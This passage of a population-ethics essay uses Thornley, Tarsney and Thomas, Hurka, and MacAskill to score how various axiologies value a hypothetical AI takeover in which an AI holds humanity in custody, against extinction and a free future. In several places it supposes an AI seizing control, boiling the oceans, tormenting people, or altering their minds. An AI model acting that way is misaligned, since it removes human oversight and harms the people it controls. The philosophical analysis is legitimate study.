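Thornley proposes an alternative that allows for incomparability without a critical level. On the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, there is often no exact amount of happiness that makes up for a given amount of suffering. One outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every acceptable exchange rate. In the simplest version, happiness gets a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and suffering gets the rest:

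value of a life = weight × happiness − (1 − weight) × suffering

The example can also use separate figures for happiness and suffering instead of welfare levels. If people in custody have dull but painless lives, with a happiness of 1 and no suffering, each life is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, so custody is definitely better than extinction. If free people have turbulent lives, with a happiness of 8 and a suffering of 7, each life is worth between −1 and 2, so the free future is incomparable with both extinction and custody.

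Thornley accepts that it is odd for a good life to be incomparable with a neutral one, but argues that the alternatives are worse. A life with some happiness and no suffering seems good, while a turbulent life may be neither good nor bad. Yet it can be unclear which is better, even after a small improvement to either.

The view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding a life is good or bad for the outcome exactly when the life is good or bad for the person. Adding happy lives with no suffering is always an improvement, so it cannot cancel other gains.

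But the view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough lives with a tiny amount of happiness and no suffering would be better than any population of wonderful lives. Thornley finds this easier to accept if we picture each tiny life as dreamless sleep with a moment of pleasure, rather than as a dreary human life, which would contain boredom and longing. But an AI might be able to keep people in such a state. Suppose there are 10^17 free people, each with a happiness of 9 and a suffering of 1. Then 10^20 sleepers, each with a happiness of 0.01, would be better at every exchange rate.

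The view also adds up lives without giving extra lives less weight as the population grows. If people in custody and people in the free future all have a happiness of 9 and a suffering of 1, custody again scores a millionth of what the free future does.

### Fixing the threshold for people in custody

Broome complained in 1992 that a single critical level is difficult to identify and justify. A range makes this problem less obvious, but someone still has to choose the endpoints.

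One way to test a critical level is to apply it to past lives. In the example, a critical level of 1.5 implies that adding the average human life so far, at welfare 1, made history worse. Anyone who finds that hard to believe should set c below 1, which makes custody at 1.4 better than extinction. But a lower threshold brings the view closer to the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough lives just above the threshold would be better than any population of wonderful lives. The test also depends on how good past lives were compared with a neutral life, and nobody has a reliable measure of that.

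Setting a higher threshold c for people in custody because they are not free would count any harm from captivity twice, since that harm already lowers their welfare figure.

The threshold could vary between kinds of being. *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism* (Williamson 2021) argues that universal and species-relative thresholds both lead to serious problems, and that thresholds relative to individuals are unsustainable. According to Mogensen, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson favour lower thresholds for species whose members have less integrated lives, and a threshold of zero for species whose members live only in the present. If this also applied to altered humans, an AI could make custody at 1.4 better than extinction by removing people's sense of their past and future, without raising their welfare.

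Someone who cannot choose a threshold might assign probabilities to several. Suppose people in custody live at 1.6, and c is equally likely to be 1 or 1.8. If a unit of welfare matters equally in both cases, each life has an expected value of 0.2, the same as with a critical level of 1.4, so custody is better than extinction. A critical range from 1 to 1.8 would make custody and extinction incomparable. Assigning probabilities makes sense if one threshold is correct but people do not know which, whereas a range fits the view that no single threshold is correct.

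## How animals, past people and other civilisations change the scores

Tarsney and Thomas prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when enough lives exist whatever happens, the average view and variable-value views behave like a critical-level view whose critical level is the mean welfare of those lives. Anyone who adopts a critical-level view has to choose the level, but here it depends on which lives are counted. The calculations so far have counted only the 10^11 past and present humans, and custody has scored higher on the average view than on the total view. Far more animals than humans have lived, and including them removes almost all of that difference.

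### How an average becomes a threshold

The background population consists of the lives that exist, at the same welfare levels, in every outcome compared. Suppose it contains Z lives with a mean welfare of z, and an outcome adds n lives at welfare w. Then:

change in the mean = (Zz + nw)/(Z + n) − z = n(w − z)/(n + Z)

The numerator of the last fraction, n(w − z), is the value of the new lives on a critical-level view with a threshold of z. The average view differs only because it divides by n + Z, which is larger for outcomes that add more people. If Z is far larger than the number of lives any outcome adds, the divisor is almost the same for all of them and makes no difference to the comparison.

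Custody's relative score is the change it makes to the mean divided by the change the free future makes. If people live equally well in both, w − z cancels out:

relative score = (10^11 / 10^17) × (10^17 + Z) / (10^11 + Z)

If we count only past humans, Z is 10^11 and custody scores 0.5, as before. The score falls to 0.01 when Z is 10^13, to two in a million when Z is 10^17, and to one in a million when Z is 10^20. Custody also scores one in a million on the total view and on any critical-level view with a threshold below 2.

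Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, the average view comes to agree with the critical-level view about which outcomes are better and by how much. The two views can agree on the ranking well before they agree on the size of the differences. On the average view, custody at welfare 3 narrowly beat a free future at welfare 2 when the background was 10^11 people at welfare 1. If twice as many people had lived in the past, custody would raise the mean to only 1.67, while the free future would still raise it to almost 2. The average view would then rank the free future first, as a critical-level view with a threshold of 1 does. But it would still give custody a score of 0.67, compared with 0.000002 on the critical-level view.

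The result also holds for variable-value views. Adding people to a large background changes both mean welfare and g, the factor that depends on population size:

- The change in the mean shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/Z as the background grows, as the formula above shows.
- The change in g shrinks faster than that. Because g has a ceiling, its rise between a population of Z/2 and one of Z must eventually become negligible. Because g flattens, each person added after that contributes no more than the average person in that stretch did.

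In a large enough background, only the change in the mean matters, so these views rank outcomes as the average view does.

Under the curve used earlier for V1, g(n) = n/(n + s), adding a life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above roughly zZ/(Z + s), which approaches z as the background outgrows the saturation scale s. With only humans in the background, changing s from 10^10 to 10^13 reduced custody's score from 0.48 to 0.01. With 6.6 × 10^17 lives in the background, the score stays between 1 × 10^-6 and 1.15 × 10^-6 whatever s is, so choosing s, which was the hardest part of applying V1 to custody, barely affects the result.

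Views that weight lives by rank give different results. Geometrism, which gives the best lives the most weight, still scores custody at 0.99995 at equal welfare, however many background lives there are. Background lives better than those in custody reduce the weight of people in custody and of free people by the same factor, and worse ones cancel out of the ratio.

Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism gives the worst-off life the most weight and each better-off life slightly less. Adding a person moves everyone better off than them down the ranking and so reduces the weight of those lives. If the background contains enough lives at 2.1, this loss exceeds what a new life at 2 adds, so both custody and the free future rank below extinction. Tarsney and Thomas derive a more extreme result, the Snobbish Conclusion. Adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background, can make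 things so much worse that no number of even better lives can make up for it. They say this "seems crazy" to them. The result is a strong reason not to use this view to judge custody.

### How many lives are in the background

If animals count, the 10^11 humans are only a small part of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. Multiplying these figures gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. For vertebrates, they assume 10^13 alive at any time over 500 million years, with the same death rate, which gives 5 × 10^20.

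These figures are meant as lower bounds. A death rate of 10% a year corresponds to a lifespan of about ten years, but most wild animals die much younger. Wild populations were probably at least as large before humans displaced them as they are now. The figures also leave out invertebrates, some of which may have welfare.

One way to reduce these numbers is to count a simple animal as less than one life. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of 1/50 for a mouse. Tarsney and Thomas also consider weighting animals by their lifespan and number of cortical neurons. Their preprint, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), calculates that a population of 10^11 mammals over 66 million years makes 6.6 × 10^18 years of life, or 6.6 × 10^16 lives of a century each. Humans have about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice, so if every mammal counts as a mouse, the total falls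 to about 2.3 × 10^13.

The table applies the formula for custody's score to these estimates, assuming that people in custody live as well as free people.

| Lives in the background | Approximate size | Custody's score on the average view |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10^11 | 0.5 |
| Mammals weighted by neurons and lifespan | 2.3 × 10^13 | 0.004 |
| Mammals at 1/50 each | 1.3 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^-6 |
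| Mammals, unweighted | 6.6 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^-6 |
| Vertebrates, unweighted | 5 × 10^20 | 10^-6 |

Counting animals, even at the heaviest discount, reduces custody's score by a factor of more than a hundred. The score stays near a half only if we exclude animals or give a typical past mammal less than about a ten-millionth of a human's weight.

Weights also need a justification. Someone who thinks that stages of a life are what ultimately matter might naturally weight animals by lifespan, and someone who thinks that sentience increases with brain size might weight them by neuron count. But Tarsney and Thomas object that any such weights conflict with the ideal of giving everyone's welfare equal consideration. In the preprint, they add that it is hard to find a plausible principle that gives animals less weight without also giving some humans less.

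A life's weight is different from its welfare level. A mouse's life may contain very little that is good or bad for the mouse, so its welfare level may be close to zero, in which case it adds almost nothing on the total view. But on the average view the mouse still adds one to the number of lives, and custody has so little effect on the mean because that number is so large.

Other civilisations could make the background larger still. Tarsney and Thomas cite evidence that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the region that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. If life arises independently in many places, over 99% of it should be out of reach. A thousand unreachable civilisations of 10^17 lives each would bring the background to 10^20 lives. Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the background is much larger than the present human population, but far less confident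 that it is larger than the whole population humanity could affect, because nobody knows whether other civilisations exist.

Animals also complicate the outcomes, because those that live after the takeover might not be part of the background. Suppose extinction leaves no wild mammals, for example because the AI boils the oceans, while custody and the free future both keep them at their present numbers. If a tenth of them die each year, custody would add 10^16 mammals over a million years, or a hundred thousand for every person, and the free future would add 10^19 over a billion years.

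If these later animals have the same mean welfare as past mammals, they dilute the free future more than they dilute custody, and custody's score rises to about 16 in a million. But if their mean welfare is 0.00002 lower, on the scale where people in custody live at 2, they cancel the whole benefit of keeping people. The main example avoids this problem by leaving out later animals. Anyone who counts past animals needs a reason to leave out later ones.

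### How good the background lives are

The size of the background determines how closely the average view follows a critical-level view, and the background's mean welfare determines the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas consider two hypotheses about that mean and call both very speculative.

If small animals make up most of the background, the mean is probably close to zero, because most of them have short lives and many die in infancy. It may be slightly negative, at least if welfare consists of pleasure and suffering. If advanced alien civilisations make up most of the background, the mean could be anywhere from very low to very high. The preprint illustrates how a few civilisations could dominate. If each planet with life produces 10^23 wild animals, and one such planet in a million gives rise to an interstellar civilisation of 10^35 individuals, members of these civilisations would outnumber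 wild animals by a million to one.

A mean close to zero makes the average view more plausible in one respect. With only humans in the background, the view ranked custody at welfare 0.8 below extinction, although people's lives there would be worth living. Adding 6.6 × 10^17 mammals at welfare zero brings the mean almost to zero, so custody at 0.8 ranks above extinction. The welfare of the ancient Egyptians then has almost no effect on the threshold, though the welfare of prehistoric animals has a large one. But including these animals also reduces custody's score to about one in a million, so a defender of the average view who counts them to rank custody above extinction must also accept that low score.

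If the mean welfare of the background population is slightly below zero, say −0.01, the average view ranks custody above extinction even when people in custody have a welfare of −0.005. Their lives would be bad for them, but less bad than the background average.

An alien background could push the threshold much further in either direction. With 10^20 aliens at welfare 3, custody and the free future both rank below extinction when people live at 2. Custody ranks above the free future because it lowers the mean by only about a billionth, compared with about 0.001 for the free future. If the aliens live at −5 instead, custody is better than extinction even when people live at −4. The same lives in custody, at 2, can therefore make custody better or worse than extinction, depending on how well the aliens live. Anyone who thinks distant aliens make up most of the background, but has no idea how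 well they live, cannot tell from the average view whether custody is better than extinction.

### Three sizes of background

Tarsney and Thomas ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population. They do not score custody. In their illustration, ten billion people live at welfare 1, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and 10^17 future people will live at welfare 2 if there is no catastrophe. The background population has a mean welfare of zero, and they rank gambles by expected value. Each figure is the number of units of welfare that each present person should be willing to lose per unit of reduction in the probability of catastrophe, for very small reductions.

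| View | Background size | Units of welfare per unit of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 10^13 | 4,001 |
| Average | 10^20 | 1.999 × 10^7 |
| Critical level of 0 | any | 2 × 10^7 |

Cutting the risk by one in a hundred million is worth a fifth of everyone's present welfare if the background population is 10^20, but only 2 × 10^-8 of a unit per person if there is no background population.

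With no background population, the mean if the catastrophe happens is the present generation's welfare. Preventing the catastrophe raises the mean from 1 to about 2, and the number of future people hardly matters. With a background of 10^13, raising the present generation's welfare by one unit changes the mean by only about a thousandth if the catastrophe happens, while the future population is still large enough to lift the mean almost to 2. Preventing the catastrophe therefore becomes more important relative to that benefit, in proportion to the size of the background. Once the background is much larger than the future population, future people also change the mean only slightly. Their effect relative to a benefit for present people then depends on their number, as on a critical-level view.

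Custody's relative score has three similar ranges, with the 10^11 people in custody in place of the present generation:

| Size of the background | Custody's score at equal welfare |
|---|---|
| Much smaller than 10^11 | close to 1 |
| Between 10^11 and 10^17 | about 10^11 / Z |
| Much larger than 10^17 | about 10^11 / 10^17 |

The human past gives a score of 0.5 because it falls on the boundary between the top two rows. In the middle range, the score depends on the size of the background and hardly at all on the size of the free future. This matters if the free future could spread through space. With 10^32 free lives instead of 10^17, a background of 5 × 10^20 vertebrates is in the middle range, so the average view and a critical-level view give custody different scores. Custody scores about 2 in ten billion on the average view and 10^-21 on the total view. The first score is more than a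 hundred billion times the second, but on both views custody is worth almost nothing compared with the free future.

Someone who holds the average view and starts to count animals should care more about custody relative to the welfare of present people, but far less about it relative to a free future. With only humans counted, custody raises the mean by 0.5. This is about six times the effect of giving one extra unit of welfare to each of the eight billion people alive if humanity then goes extinct. With a background of 10^20 lives at welfare zero, both effects are tiny, but custody's is 25 times as large as the other.

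### Repugnant and sadistic additions

People who adopt the average view or a variable-value view often do so to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without accepting the Strong Sadistic Conclusion that critical-level views imply. The theorems show that both problems return, in a slightly different form, when there is a large background. Tarsney and Thomas define the two forms as follows:

- Repugnant Addition: for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a background to which it would be better to add some population of people with lives barely worth living.
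- Strong Sadistic Addition: for any population of people with terrible lives, there is a background to which adding it would be better than adding some population of people with good lives.

Repugnant Addition follows when the background mean is zero or below, and the example already contains a case. Earlier, the total view ranked a free future of 10^17 people at welfare 0.000003 above custody at welfare 2. With only humans in the background, the average view disagreed strongly and placed that future below even extinction. Adding 6.6 × 10^17 mammals at welfare zero gives these means:

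| Outcome | Mean welfare |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 1.5 × 10^-7 |
| Custody at 2 | 4.5 × 10^-7 |
| Free future at 0.000003 | 5.3 × 10^-7 |

The average view now implies, as the total view does, that the enormous population with lives barely worth living is better. If past animals count and their mean welfare is close to zero, this applies to the actual world, so defenders of the average view cannot dismiss it as a remote possibility.

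The average view implies Strong Sadistic Addition when the background mean is positive. Suppose that 10^20 aliens have a welfare level of 1.5. If an AI torments 10^11 people at −10, the mean falls by about a hundred-millionth. If humanity governs itself for a billion years and 10^17 people live at 1.4, the mean falls by about a ten-thousandth. The average view therefore ranks the torment above human self-government, as does a critical-level view with a threshold of 1.5.

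Tarsney and Thomas find these implications nearly as counterintuitive as the original Repugnant and Strong Sadistic Conclusions. They also point out that the average view and variable-value views have one disadvantage compared with any additive view. An additive view of the kind they consider implies only one of the original conclusions, depending on its critical level, whereas the average view and variable-value views imply versions of both, depending on the background population. Because the background population's mean welfare can take almost any value, these views can even imply that it is better to add people with extremely bad lives than people with extremely good ones.

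A defender might reply that every theory has this problem. Budolfson and Spears argue that no plausible axiology can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion once we count all its instances, including those that add people to an existing population, and conclude that avoiding it should not be a condition for accepting a theory. If they are right, Repugnant Addition is no reason to prefer the total view. But there is also less reason to prefer the average view, since avoiding repugnant trade-offs was one of its main attractions. Their argument also does not make it easier to accept that torment could be better than a free future of good lives.

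Because these views depend on the background, people who hold them are also easy to manipulate. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total view. The Andromedans could breed an enormous number of small animals with welfare close to zero and send evidence of this to the Milky Way. People there would then have to act almost as if they accepted the total view. If they had previously counted only 10^11 humans and given custody a score of 0.5, learning of 10^20 such animals would reduce that score to one in a million.

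Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this a serious objection, because almost every agent can be exploited in some way. In the preprint, they also note that the Andromedans could change very little if the background were already enormous.

### What the theorems leave open

By the theorems, these views agree with a critical-level view when the background population is large enough, but the size needed depends on the outcomes being compared. For the average view, Tarsney and Thomas give a formula for a background size above which the rankings must agree. A larger background is needed for custody's score to be close to the critical-level figure. At equal welfare, the score is within 10% of that figure only if the background is at least about ten times as large as the free future. For a free future of 10^17 lives, there have been enough past vertebrates to meet this condition, but slightly too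 few past mammals.

No such formula exists for variable-value views in general, because g can stay almost linear up to any population size before it levels off. Suppose s is 10^30 and the background is 10^20 aliens at welfare 3. The average view ranks a free future at welfare 2 below extinction, but V1 ranks it above extinction because V1's threshold is only 3 × 10^-10. That threshold approaches 3 only when the background is much larger than 10^30. A defender of V1 can therefore avoid the influence of distant aliens by choosing a very large saturation scale, but V1 then agrees closely with the total view, and custody still scores one in a million.

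Tarsney and Thomas show that if the total view and the average view both rank one outcome above another, V1 does too, wherever its curve levels off. This is not guaranteed for V2, on which increases in the mean can matter less as the mean rises.

The average view also seems unable to rank the three outcomes if infinitely many beings exist out of reach, because nothing humanity does would then change the mean. The preprint suggests that when two infinite worlds differ only in a finite number of lives, the average view could rank them by the critical-level view that it approaches as the background population grows. Custody at welfare 2 would then score exactly one in a million, provided the background mean was below 2.

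This proposal requires a mean for an infinite population, and that mean can depend on the order in which the lives are counted. One method is to average over larger and larger regions of space and time and see whether the result converges. If it doesn't, or if it converges to different values from different starting points, the average view has no critical level, so its ranking of custody is undefined.

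## Restricting which lives and times are counted

Counting past animals and distant civilisations reduced custody's score on the average view from about a half to about one in a million. Someone who wants to keep the higher score needs a reason to leave those lives out. They could count only lives that people can still affect, or average within periods instead of over all history. They could also give up averages and limit how much value humanity can add.

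### Counting only lives that people can still affect

Tarsney and Thomas discuss a causal domain restriction, which they trace to Bostrom. Under this proposal, people making decisions apply their axiology only to lives in their causal future, roughly the region of space and time that light leaving now could reach. This excludes the dead and the inhabitants of unreachable galaxies.

The restriction explains why the welfare of ancient people seems irrelevant to today's choices. It also makes the average view easier to apply, because nobody knows how many beings live beyond the reachable universe or how well they live.

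Leaving out people who died before the takeover also raises custody's score. The eight billion people alive at the takeover still count, since part of their lives lies ahead. If their welfare is 1, the mean is 1 after extinction, 1.93 with custody and almost 2 with the free future, so custody scores 0.93. Even 100,000 years of custody would score 0.56, compared with 0.09 when all past humans count.

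Tarsney and Thomas object that the restriction gives up one of the most appealing ideas in consequentialism, that people have reason to make the world as a whole better. It is much harder to explain why anyone should improve their own causal future while making the world worse. Suppose that mean welfare over history so far is 1, that the eight billion people alive at the takeover have welfare of 0.5, and that people in custody would have welfare of 0.8. Custody would raise the mean among the lives that count under the restriction from 0.5 to 0.78, but lower the mean over all of history from 1 to 0.9. Someone who applies the restriction should therefore prefer custody to extinction while believing that custody makes the world worse.

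The restriction can also create conflict between people who hold the same theory. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, agents A and B both want the highest average welfare in their own causal future. A acts first and must create either one person with a neutral life, who will be dead before B acts, or one person at welfare −1, who will live later. B then creates either three people at welfare 5 or one person at 6.

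| A creates | B creates | Mean in A's future | Mean in B's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral life | One person at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Neutral life | Three people at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Life at −1 | One person at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Life at −1 | Three people at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If A creates the neutral life, B will ignore it and create one person at 6, which gives A a mean of 3. If A creates the bad life, B will create three people to dilute it, which gives A a mean of 3.5. So A creates a needless bad life, even though A and B have the same values and perfect information. Both would have preferred the neutral life followed by three people at 5, but A knows that B would not create the three people after a neutral life.

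Tarsney and Thomas credit the argument to Wlodek Rabinowicz and note that Hurka described similar conflicts in 1982. They leave readers to decide how serious the problem is. A single person whose judgement changes over time might avoid it by sticking to a plan, but different generations cannot easily do that.

Custody would last for ten thousand generations, so such conflicts could easily arise. Suppose people live at 3 for the first 500,000 years, then conditions worsen so that one generation lives at 0.9 and everyone after them lives at 1. At the takeover, the restricted average view favours ending humanity when conditions worsen, because the mean would be 2.72 instead of 1.93. Once the generation at 0.9 is alive, however, the view favours continuing, because the happier people before them no longer count and continuing would raise the mean from 0.9 to almost 1.

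Tarsney and Thomas also doubt that the restriction removes enough lives. Most choices hardly change how many wild animals will live at each welfare level over the next century, even if they change which animals are born. A conservative estimate of those animals includes 10^12 mammals and 10^14 vertebrates. If that many would live whether humanity went extinct, entered custody or stayed free, counting them would reduce custody's score to about 0.09 if only mammals count and 0.001 if all vertebrates do.

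A takeover might affect wild animals far more than most choices do, but that does not help the case for custody. Suppose that extinction ends all wildlife, while custody and the free future keep wild mammals at their present numbers with an average welfare of zero. Custody would then include 10^16 later mammals and the free future 10^19. Mean welfare would be about 0.07 after extinction, counting the people and mammals alive at the takeover, but only 0.00002 with custody and 0.02 with the free future. The restricted average view would rank both below extinction, even though every added human would have a good life. Defenders of custody can keep its high score only by excluding animals as well as the past.

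### Averages taken period by period

Hurka distinguishes averaging over moments from averaging over whole lives. Someone who averages also has to decide which times to include and how to combine averages from different times. These choices greatly change custody's score, even when people in custody live as well as free people and only humans are counted.

| Version of the average view | Custody's score |
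|---|---|
| One average over all human lives | 0.5 |
| One average over lives that begin after the takeover | 1, if an empty future is worth less than 2 |
| An average for each century, added up | 0.001 |
| An average for each inhabited century, then averaged | 0.77 |

The last score assumes that humanity has existed for 300,000 years, with a mean welfare of 1 in every century. The score is high because custody lasts 10,000 centuries, while the past covers only 3,000. But this version has the same problem as an average over all lives, since adding a century of good lives makes history worse if that century is below average.

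Adding up the averages avoids that problem. It is also the approach that Grill favours. Past centuries again cancel out. Custody lasts 10,000 centuries and the free future lasts ten million, each with a mean of 2:

relative score = (10,000 × 2) / (10,000,000 × 2) = 0.001

That is a thousand times custody's score on the total view, because the size of each generation no longer matters. An AI that kept a thousand people at a time for a million years would score the same as one that kept ten million at a time for as long. But at equal welfare, custody could score a half only if it lasted half a billion years.

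Because time still adds up without limit, a version of the Repugnant Conclusion returns, as Hurka pointed out. Suppose people in the free future have a welfare of 0.003, so their lives are barely worth living. Ten million centuries at that level add up to 30,000, while 10,000 centuries in custody at a welfare of 2 add up to 20,000, so the free future counts as better. Grill is not convinced by this objection, since any view that values humanity's survival for its own sake must give some value to additional time. But people who turned to averages because they thought quality should outweigh quantity may find the result hard to accept.

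The length of a period also needs a justification. Using years rather than centuries makes no difference here. But if each period lasts ten million years, custody occupies part of one period and the free future fills a hundred, so custody scores 0.01. If the whole billion years is one period, custody scores 1. A period of about a lifetime seems the least arbitrary, because it mostly groups people with their contemporaries, but it gives custody the lowest of these scores.

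Averaging by period still has the average view's problems with adding people within a period. Suppose a century of custody contains ten million people at welfare 2. Adding another ten million at welfare 1 lowers that century's mean to 1.5, while adding one million at −1 lowers it only to 1.73. The sum of averages therefore ranks adding the bad lives above adding the good ones.

Averaging by period excludes prehistoric animals, but each period's average still includes the animals alive at the same time as people. On the earlier estimate, about 10^12 wild mammals die in a century. If their welfare is zero, the mean for each century is about 0.00002 in custody and 0.02 in the free future. Including these animals brings custody's score back down to about one in a million, the same as on the total view.

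In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use an economic model to study how the risk of extinction affects people's willingness to postpone benefits. They weight each period's utility per person by the size of the population raised to a power θ between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0 adds up the average utility of each period, setting it to 1 adds up the totals, and values in between give intermediate views.

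The population in their model grows or shrinks at a constant rate. If we use the same weights for the constant populations in the example and set aside the risk of extinction, custody's score is:

relative score = (1/1000) × (1/1000)^θ

The first factor reflects custody's shorter duration, and the second reflects its smaller population. Custody scores 0.001 when θ is 0, about 0.00003 when θ is 0.5, and 0.000001 when θ is 1. So no compromise of this kind gives custody a higher score than adding up averages does. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people's preferences may be closer to the average end, but they do not estimate θ.

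The model also includes a constant risk, M, that humanity goes extinct in any period. This can greatly raise custody's score, because a free future that might end early is worth less in expectation. If the risk is 0.01% per century in both custody and the free future, the free future lasts about 10,000 centuries in expectation and custody about 6,300. Custody then scores 0.63 with θ at 0, but only 0.0006 with θ at 1. These scores compare futures of uncertain length, whereas the main example assumes that the free future lasts its full billion years.

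### A cap on humanity's contribution

Another way to raise custody's score is to limit how much total welfare can matter. MacAskill and Assadi describe bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling. A simple version is:

value = W / (W + b)

W is the total welfare of all humans, including past people, and b is the amount of welfare at which value reaches half its maximum. If b is 10^11, extinction is worth 0.5, custody 0.75 and the free future almost 1, so custody scores 0.5. If b is 10^13, custody scores 0.02. When the free future is close to the ceiling, the formula simplifies to:

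relative score ≈ welfare added by custody / (past welfare + welfare added by custody + b)

Hurka's V1 limits the weight given to population size but multiplies that weight by mean welfare, so it can count the addition of a good life as a loss. Capping total welfare instead ensures that a good life never counts as a loss. With b set to 10^11, custody at welfare 0.8 scores 0.29, whereas the average view ranked it below extinction.

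A capped view of this kind ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the total view, because more total welfare always has more value. It therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion. With b at 10^11, a free future at welfare 0.000003 is worth 0.8, slightly more than custody's 0.75. The cap changes the differences in value between outcomes, and this can change which gambles are better.

For custody to score well, the cap must apply to humanity alone. If it applies to the whole universe, and beings elsewhere have 10^20 units of welfare in every outcome, even the free future increases total welfare by only 0.2%. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so custody scores about one in a million whether b is 10^11 or 10^13. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a view with a cap on the value of the whole universe will usually act like a view without one.

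Capping humanity's contribution avoids this, but the score still depends on the past. With b at 10^11, custody's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.15 if past people had 10^12 units of welfare instead of 10^11. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that the best choice today could depend on how well ancient societies lived. With the cap, the past can change whether custody is better than a gamble on freedom, though not whether it is better than extinction.

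A cap low enough to help custody also implies that humanity has already achieved much of the value it could. With b at 10^11, history so far has half the maximum possible value. With b at 10^13, it has only 1%, but custody then scores 0.02. When past welfare counts, custody cannot score more than two thirds, however low the cap.

A cap on humanity's contribution can also favour an option that is worse for the universe. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes this as a violation of stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. To see how this happens, suppose that a fair coin toss determines whether distant beings have no welfare or 10^11 units, and that only welfare humanity adds from now on counts towards its cap:

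| Option | Humanity adds if distant welfare is 0 | Humanity adds if distant welfare is 10^11 | Possible totals for the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10^11 | 10^11 | 10^11 or 2 × 10^11 |
| Variable | 2.1 × 10^11 | 0.1 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^11 or 2.1 × 10^11 |

The variable option gives the universe an even chance of the higher figure in each pair, so it is clearly better overall. But with b at 10^11, the expected value of humanity's contribution is 0.5 for the steady option and 0.38 for the variable one, so the capped view ranks the steady option higher. A defender of that view has to explain why it matters so much that the welfare comes from humanity and not from someone else.

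### Capping good and bad things separately or together

Real futures contain suffering as well as happiness, so a capped view also needs a rule for combining them. Joint capping subtracts the bads from the goods and then caps the result, while separate capping caps each before subtracting. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate capping more natural, but it can make the value of a huge future depend on a tiny proportion of suffering.

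Suppose that only added lives count and b is 10^11. Custody contains 2 × 10^11 units of goods and no bads, so it is worth 0.67. The free future contains 2 × 10^17 units of goods and a millionth as many units of bads, or 2 × 10^11. That is roughly the amount of bads there would be if each person spent just under an hour of their century suffering as intensely as they were otherwise happy. The goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.67, so the free future is worth 0.33, half as much as custody, although it contains a million times as much happiness.

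This result hardly changes if custody has the same proportion of suffering. Its bads would come to 200,000 units, far too few to matter when b is 10^11. Even if custody's bads were a tenth of its goods, it would still be worth 0.5. If the free future's bads were also a tenth of its goods, both would be close to their caps, and the free future would be hardly better than extinction. Separate capping favours custody because custody is too small to contain much suffering in total.

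Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about a civilisation that uses all 10^22 stars within reach. If a cap is low enough that a utopia in a single solar system would achieve half the possible value, devoting one part in 10^22 of the resources to bads would remove more than half the civilisation's value.

Joint capping avoids this extreme sensitivity. If the free future's bads are a millionth of its goods, it is again worth almost 1, and custody is worth 0.67. But joint capping has a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. Suppose that a free future contains 10^17 units of goods and the same amount of bads, so it is worth no more than extinction. Adding 2 × 10^11 units of goods, an increase of two in a million, raises its value to 0.67. This makes it as good as custody with no suffering, even though it still contains an enormous amount of suffering.

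Both methods also need a rule for futures that are bad overall. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system in which a huge number of beings will suffer horribly. A new technology might end civilisation painlessly before this happens, but if it fails to, it will create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If bads instead have the same cap as goods, with b at 10^11, and the original suffering amounts to 10^13 units, a chance of just under 1% is enough, because the original suffering is already close to the limit. MacAskill and Assadi therefore reject a lower limit on value.

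If goods have a limit and bads do not, however, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh any benefit. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if a utopia in one solar system is close to the limit, humanity's survival is bad in expectation when the chance that all reachable stars will be put to the worst possible use exceeds about one in 10^22. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that extinction might still not be preferable if aliens would then settle this part of the universe and create an even greater risk.

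The same asymmetry makes custody look safer than freedom. Suppose that only added lives count, b is 10^11, and bads lower value in proportion to their amount. A one-in-two-million chance that the free future would put its 10^17 people at −2 would then cancel its expected benefit. Custody would remain better than extinction until the chance of its 10^11 people being at −2 reached 25%. This assumes that an AI in control would never cause suffering on a larger scale, which nobody could guarantee.

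### What common-sense utopia supports

The best argument for a cap comes from the future described earlier, in which a hundred billion people are free and happy. MacAskill and his co-authors call it common-sense utopia. People can live on Earth or beyond it and choose among many cultures. War has ended, science continues to advance, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. Without a cap, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than a guarantee of this utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that something seems wrong with that conclusion.

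A cap also avoids some problems with tiny probabilities. In the St Petersburg game, each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so the expected prize is infinite and any finite price seems worth paying. If value is capped, the price worth paying is limited too. Defenders of capped views can argue that avoiding such results is worth some dependence on the past, especially since average and variable-value views also depend on the past.

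This argument supports some cap, but not one low enough to give custody a high score. In an illustration of how capped views work, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8. Suppose the utopia lasts a million years, its people live at welfare 2, and only added lives count. It then contains 2 × 10^15 units of welfare, so a value of 0.8 requires b to be 5 × 10^14, and custody scores 0.0004. If the utopia lasts a billion years, b must be 5 × 10^17, and custody scores 1.4 in a million.

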